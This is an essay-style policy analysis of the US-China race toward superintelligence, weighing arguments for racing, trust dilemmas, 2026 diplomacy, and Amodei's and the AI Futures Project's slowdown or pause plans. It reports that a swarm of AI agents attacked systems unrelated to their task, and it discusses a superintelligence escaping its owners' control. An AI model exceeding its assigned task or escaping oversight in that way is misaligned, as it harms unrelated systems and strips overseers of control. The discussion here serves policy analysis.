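In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms for its use, so democracies should lead. They already have far more compute, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Their task is largely to keep this advantage by not helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. This is partly an argument for holding China back, which the United States could do without developing AI any faster itself.

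Other advocates expect the winner to gain a military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That year Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) collects these statements and then argues against them.

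Amodei also fears what a dictatorship could do with the technology. According to a critical essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, he has described possibilities such as swarms of billions of armed drones and a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that can see everything anyone does. A government with such tools might never fall. This is the best reason to accept a dangerous race, because even a small reduction in the chance of a permanent harm matters a great deal.

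But human extinction would be permanent too, and racing may make it more likely. Suppose extinction counts as a harm of 100 and permanent dictatorship as 60, and that racing makes the dictatorship 20 percentage points less likely. Racing then prevents an expected harm of 12, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of extinction by less than 12 percentage points. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be as bad as extinction should accept an increase of up to 20 points. Fear of China is therefore not enough to justify racing without an estimate of how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe.

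### Is China racing?

China is competing in AI. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the Chinese company DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. But Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested several times as much in 2025 alone, and the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting industry, science and public services to use AI.

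*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* calls an American victory highly plausible because "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing". Now that Chinese models are usually no more than a year behind, it is harder to claim that only one side is racing. But a country can stay close without trying to be first, by copying what works, as Britain did when it let France launch the first armoured warship. There is good evidence that China follows closely and invests heavily, but much less that its government has begun a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Such a programme might be secret, though it would need huge data centres and many advanced chips, which are hard to hide.

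Chinese officials talk about the dangers of AI more readily than President Trump does. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). On December 8, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and for a global framework based on broad consensus (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

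A government can make such statements without acting on them, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Chinese leadership also has a selfish reason for caution. Amodei said in a post on X on December 6 that China may limit its own AI development because AI threatens the Communist Party, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China* (2026). If he is right, p is lower than advocates of racing usually assume. China would probably keep developing AI if the United States slowed down, but it might not go as fast as it could.

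American policy could also change China's. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). One Chinese policy observer complained that Amodei accepts the need for eventual cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These complaints appeared in a state newspaper and are partly propaganda, but they are also what we would expect to hear from Beijing in a security dilemma.

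### What would the lead be for?

A lead prevents a later race only if the leader does something with it. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* expects an American AGI to set off a Chinese emergency programme, because China would then know that AGI was possible and could borrow or steal much of the method. The essay lists what the United States might do in the year or two before China caught up:

- hack Chinese AI programmes as hard as possible, short of nuclear war
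- lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on mainland China
- share or license the technology to buy China off
- do nothing, and enjoy economic growth of 10% or more until the Chinese systems arrive.

The essay argues that supporters of a race should say which option they would choose and why a government would carry it out instead of settling for something easier. It also argues that they can't count on the AGIs to find a solution, because the only workable plans the AGIs find may be ones people are unwilling to carry out.

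Some advocates of racing have proposed using a lead to negotiate an end to the competition. In 2024 Aschenbrenner suggested that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for staying out of the race. The same year, Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies with superior AI could eventually persuade its rivals to give up competing in exchange for the benefits. He thought this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Cold War.

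This is the most serious answer because it doesn't require a war, and the benefits of superintelligence might be far more tempting than the nuclear power that the Baruch Plan offered Stalin. But it has the commitment problem that Fearon describes, because the United States would be getting stronger every month and China would have no way to hold it to its promises afterwards. China might reasonably prefer to keep its own programme, even a much weaker one. The offer would be more believable before the race was decided, when the United States could still give up something that mattered, such as its freedom to build superintelligence alone.

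Another answer is that a lead gives the winner time to be careful. A company or country that is a year ahead can stop for several months at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. This is a real benefit, but each month the United States pauses leaves it one month less to use its supremacy to bargain for a way to avoid the later race.

Some advocates expect the lead to grow, because AI that improves itself could turn a few months' advantage into an overwhelming one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter, and China is strong in several of them. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all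 of these.

The American atomic monopoly is a discouraging precedent. It lasted much longer than the current American lead in AI, yet the United States neither stopped the Soviet programme nor reached an agreement with the Soviets. Superintelligence might give the leader options that did not exist in 1945, such as disabling a rival's programme without killing anyone. But that would still be an attack on a nuclear power, and no American government has said it would carry one out.

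### Is winning worth having?

Two countries can race even when neither gains from it. Each may hurry because it sees the other hurrying, even if whoever finishes first will be unable to control what it has built. People use the race to justify imposing serious risks on others, and to dismiss cooperation on the grounds that the other side is bound to want to win. Both conclusions need evidence that a country gains by going fast, and the fact that both countries are hurrying isn't evidence of that.

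Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence would not be worthwhile, even if its advocates' assumptions are correct. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They then derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The first is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what was at stake, which contradicts the argument for racing; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely at such a scale; or if China thought it could win the race itself, which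 requires a close race that the United States might lose.

Advocates of racing can answer that nuclear deterrence would make China hesitate to attack American soil, and that states often let a rival's dangerous programme go ahead, as the United States did with the Soviet bomb. Both points make an attack less likely, though China would have a stronger motive than the United States had if it expected to become permanently defenceless. The cordial meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 suggest that neither government yet expects AI to leave the loser in that position. If so, the risk of war is low for now, but neither government is acting on the assumption that makes winning so valuable.

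The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman point out that if military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Winning therefore matters most if progress is extremely rapid, when developers would also have the least time to make the system safe.

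Amodei replies that careful developers can make these risks very small, and that somebody less careful would otherwise build advanced AI first. His argument depends on careful developers having enough time, and a close race gives them less. It also depends on how the two dangers compare. In niplav's calculation, the risk of extinction from an American-led race affected the result more than the chance of winning.

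The third danger is that the winners would gain too much power at home. The officials and executives who controlled a superintelligence could escape the checks that elections, courts and legislatures impose, especially if the government had built it quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman think a successful project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. An advocate of racing can reply that victory by a democracy is still a better bet than victory by a one-party state, which has few such checks to lose. That seems right, but it doesn't show that either victory would be better than an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence.

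### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. Let t be the chance that the rival holds back. With the invented values in the first row of the table, holding back is worth 100 × t, and racing is worth 80 × t + 50 × (1 − t). Holding back is therefore better only if the country can trust its rival to do the same with a probability above about 71%.

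| | Both hold back | We race alone | Both race | We hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 71% |
| A more dangerous race | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| We detect cheating in time to catch up | 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 50% |

The more dangerous both sides think the race is, the less trust they need to hold back. Good monitoring and the ability to restart quickly also reduce the trust needed. But if a country values winning alone at more than the 100 it assigns to joint restraint, it should race however much it trusts its rival, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute between supporters of a democratic lead and supporters of an agreement is therefore partly about whether an American victory would be better than joint restraint. In his post of December 6, Amodei said that if there were a truly global and verifiable pause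 that included China, "then yes, we should do it". His position, perhaps surprisingly, fits the trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

Verification is the weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, as in past cases where inspection worked. That looks doubtful by 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to ordinary businesses and use the same chips to serve customers, train models and do research. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre more easily than they could tell what the chips were doing. A limit on large training runs might still be practical, but inspectors would need much more access to check it than to count battleships in a shipyard.

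### What the governments have agreed

The two governments took some small steps at the September 2026 summit, where they created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI".

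In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

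An incident channel could make the race less dangerous by helping the two governments tell an accident from an attack, but it doesn't make either of them slow down. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. The exchange on testing may be more useful, because two countries that measure dangerous capabilities the same way would find it easier to agree on a limit later.

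In the US, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29 that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei is more positive and says the accord encourages companies to admit independent evaluators. If companies do, the evaluators could one day check whether they were keeping to a speed limit on AI development, but the accord doesn't set one.

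An agreement to slow down is still a long way off, but the United States and China are talking. The United States and the Soviet Union held no such talks about the hydrogen bomb before the first test.

### Slow down, or pause first?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should improve its models more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

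Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development in about the summer of 2026, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

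In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposes a law requiring a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. But he also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he supported a global pause if it could be verified, called the chances of getting one "very low", and added that "we should try". The two statements are consistent only if the first is about a pause without China. He considers a gradual slowdown more realistic, with democracies constraining China through security measures and export controls while China restrains itself.

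Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks that even this goes too far. The AI Futures Project thinks it doesn't go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out the group's alternative:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
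2. It then tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States resumes as slowly as it can without losing, and looks for ways to slow China down.

Lifland and Amodei both accept that the United States shouldn't let China win a race to superintelligence, and both would welcome a joint pause. They disagree about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, compared with the length of the American lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and that the lead is much shorter, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei seems to think that one or two extra years would achieve a great deal, in which case the democracies could do most of the safety work on their own.

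However, Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An extra year would use up all of it, and two years would exceed it. He could answer that export controls would lengthen the lead, and that Chinese companies would slow down too if they had fewer American advances to copy. Both are plausible, but neither is certain to add a year. Beijing also cites the measures that lengthen the lead as proof of hostility, so they may make the third step of his plan harder.

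The specific measures would also gain much less than a year. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout takeoff. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. This power could add far more time, depending on how strictly officials applied it.

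The AI Futures Project's plan takes more risk at the start. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of the American lead, and China might drag out the talks while it caught up. The Joint Chiefs raised the same objection to a nuclear test ban in 1954. The third step limits this danger because the United States could resume while it was still ahead, but only if it noticed in time that China was stalling and its companies had kept the staff and chips to restart.

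A short pause would set the United States back relatively little if it failed, and it would produce evidence about p that no one can get by argument. That seems a good reason to try one, provided Washington decides beforehand how much of its lead it is willing to lose, though the reason is weaker if the lead turns out to be only a few months. A joint pause that began on an agreed date would avoid most of the risk, and Washington could propose one without stopping first.

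Beijing has not had to respond to any such proposal. Mao Ning was answering a question about a chief executive's post, and neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Trump has rejected calls for a pause because he thinks restrictions would give China an edge.
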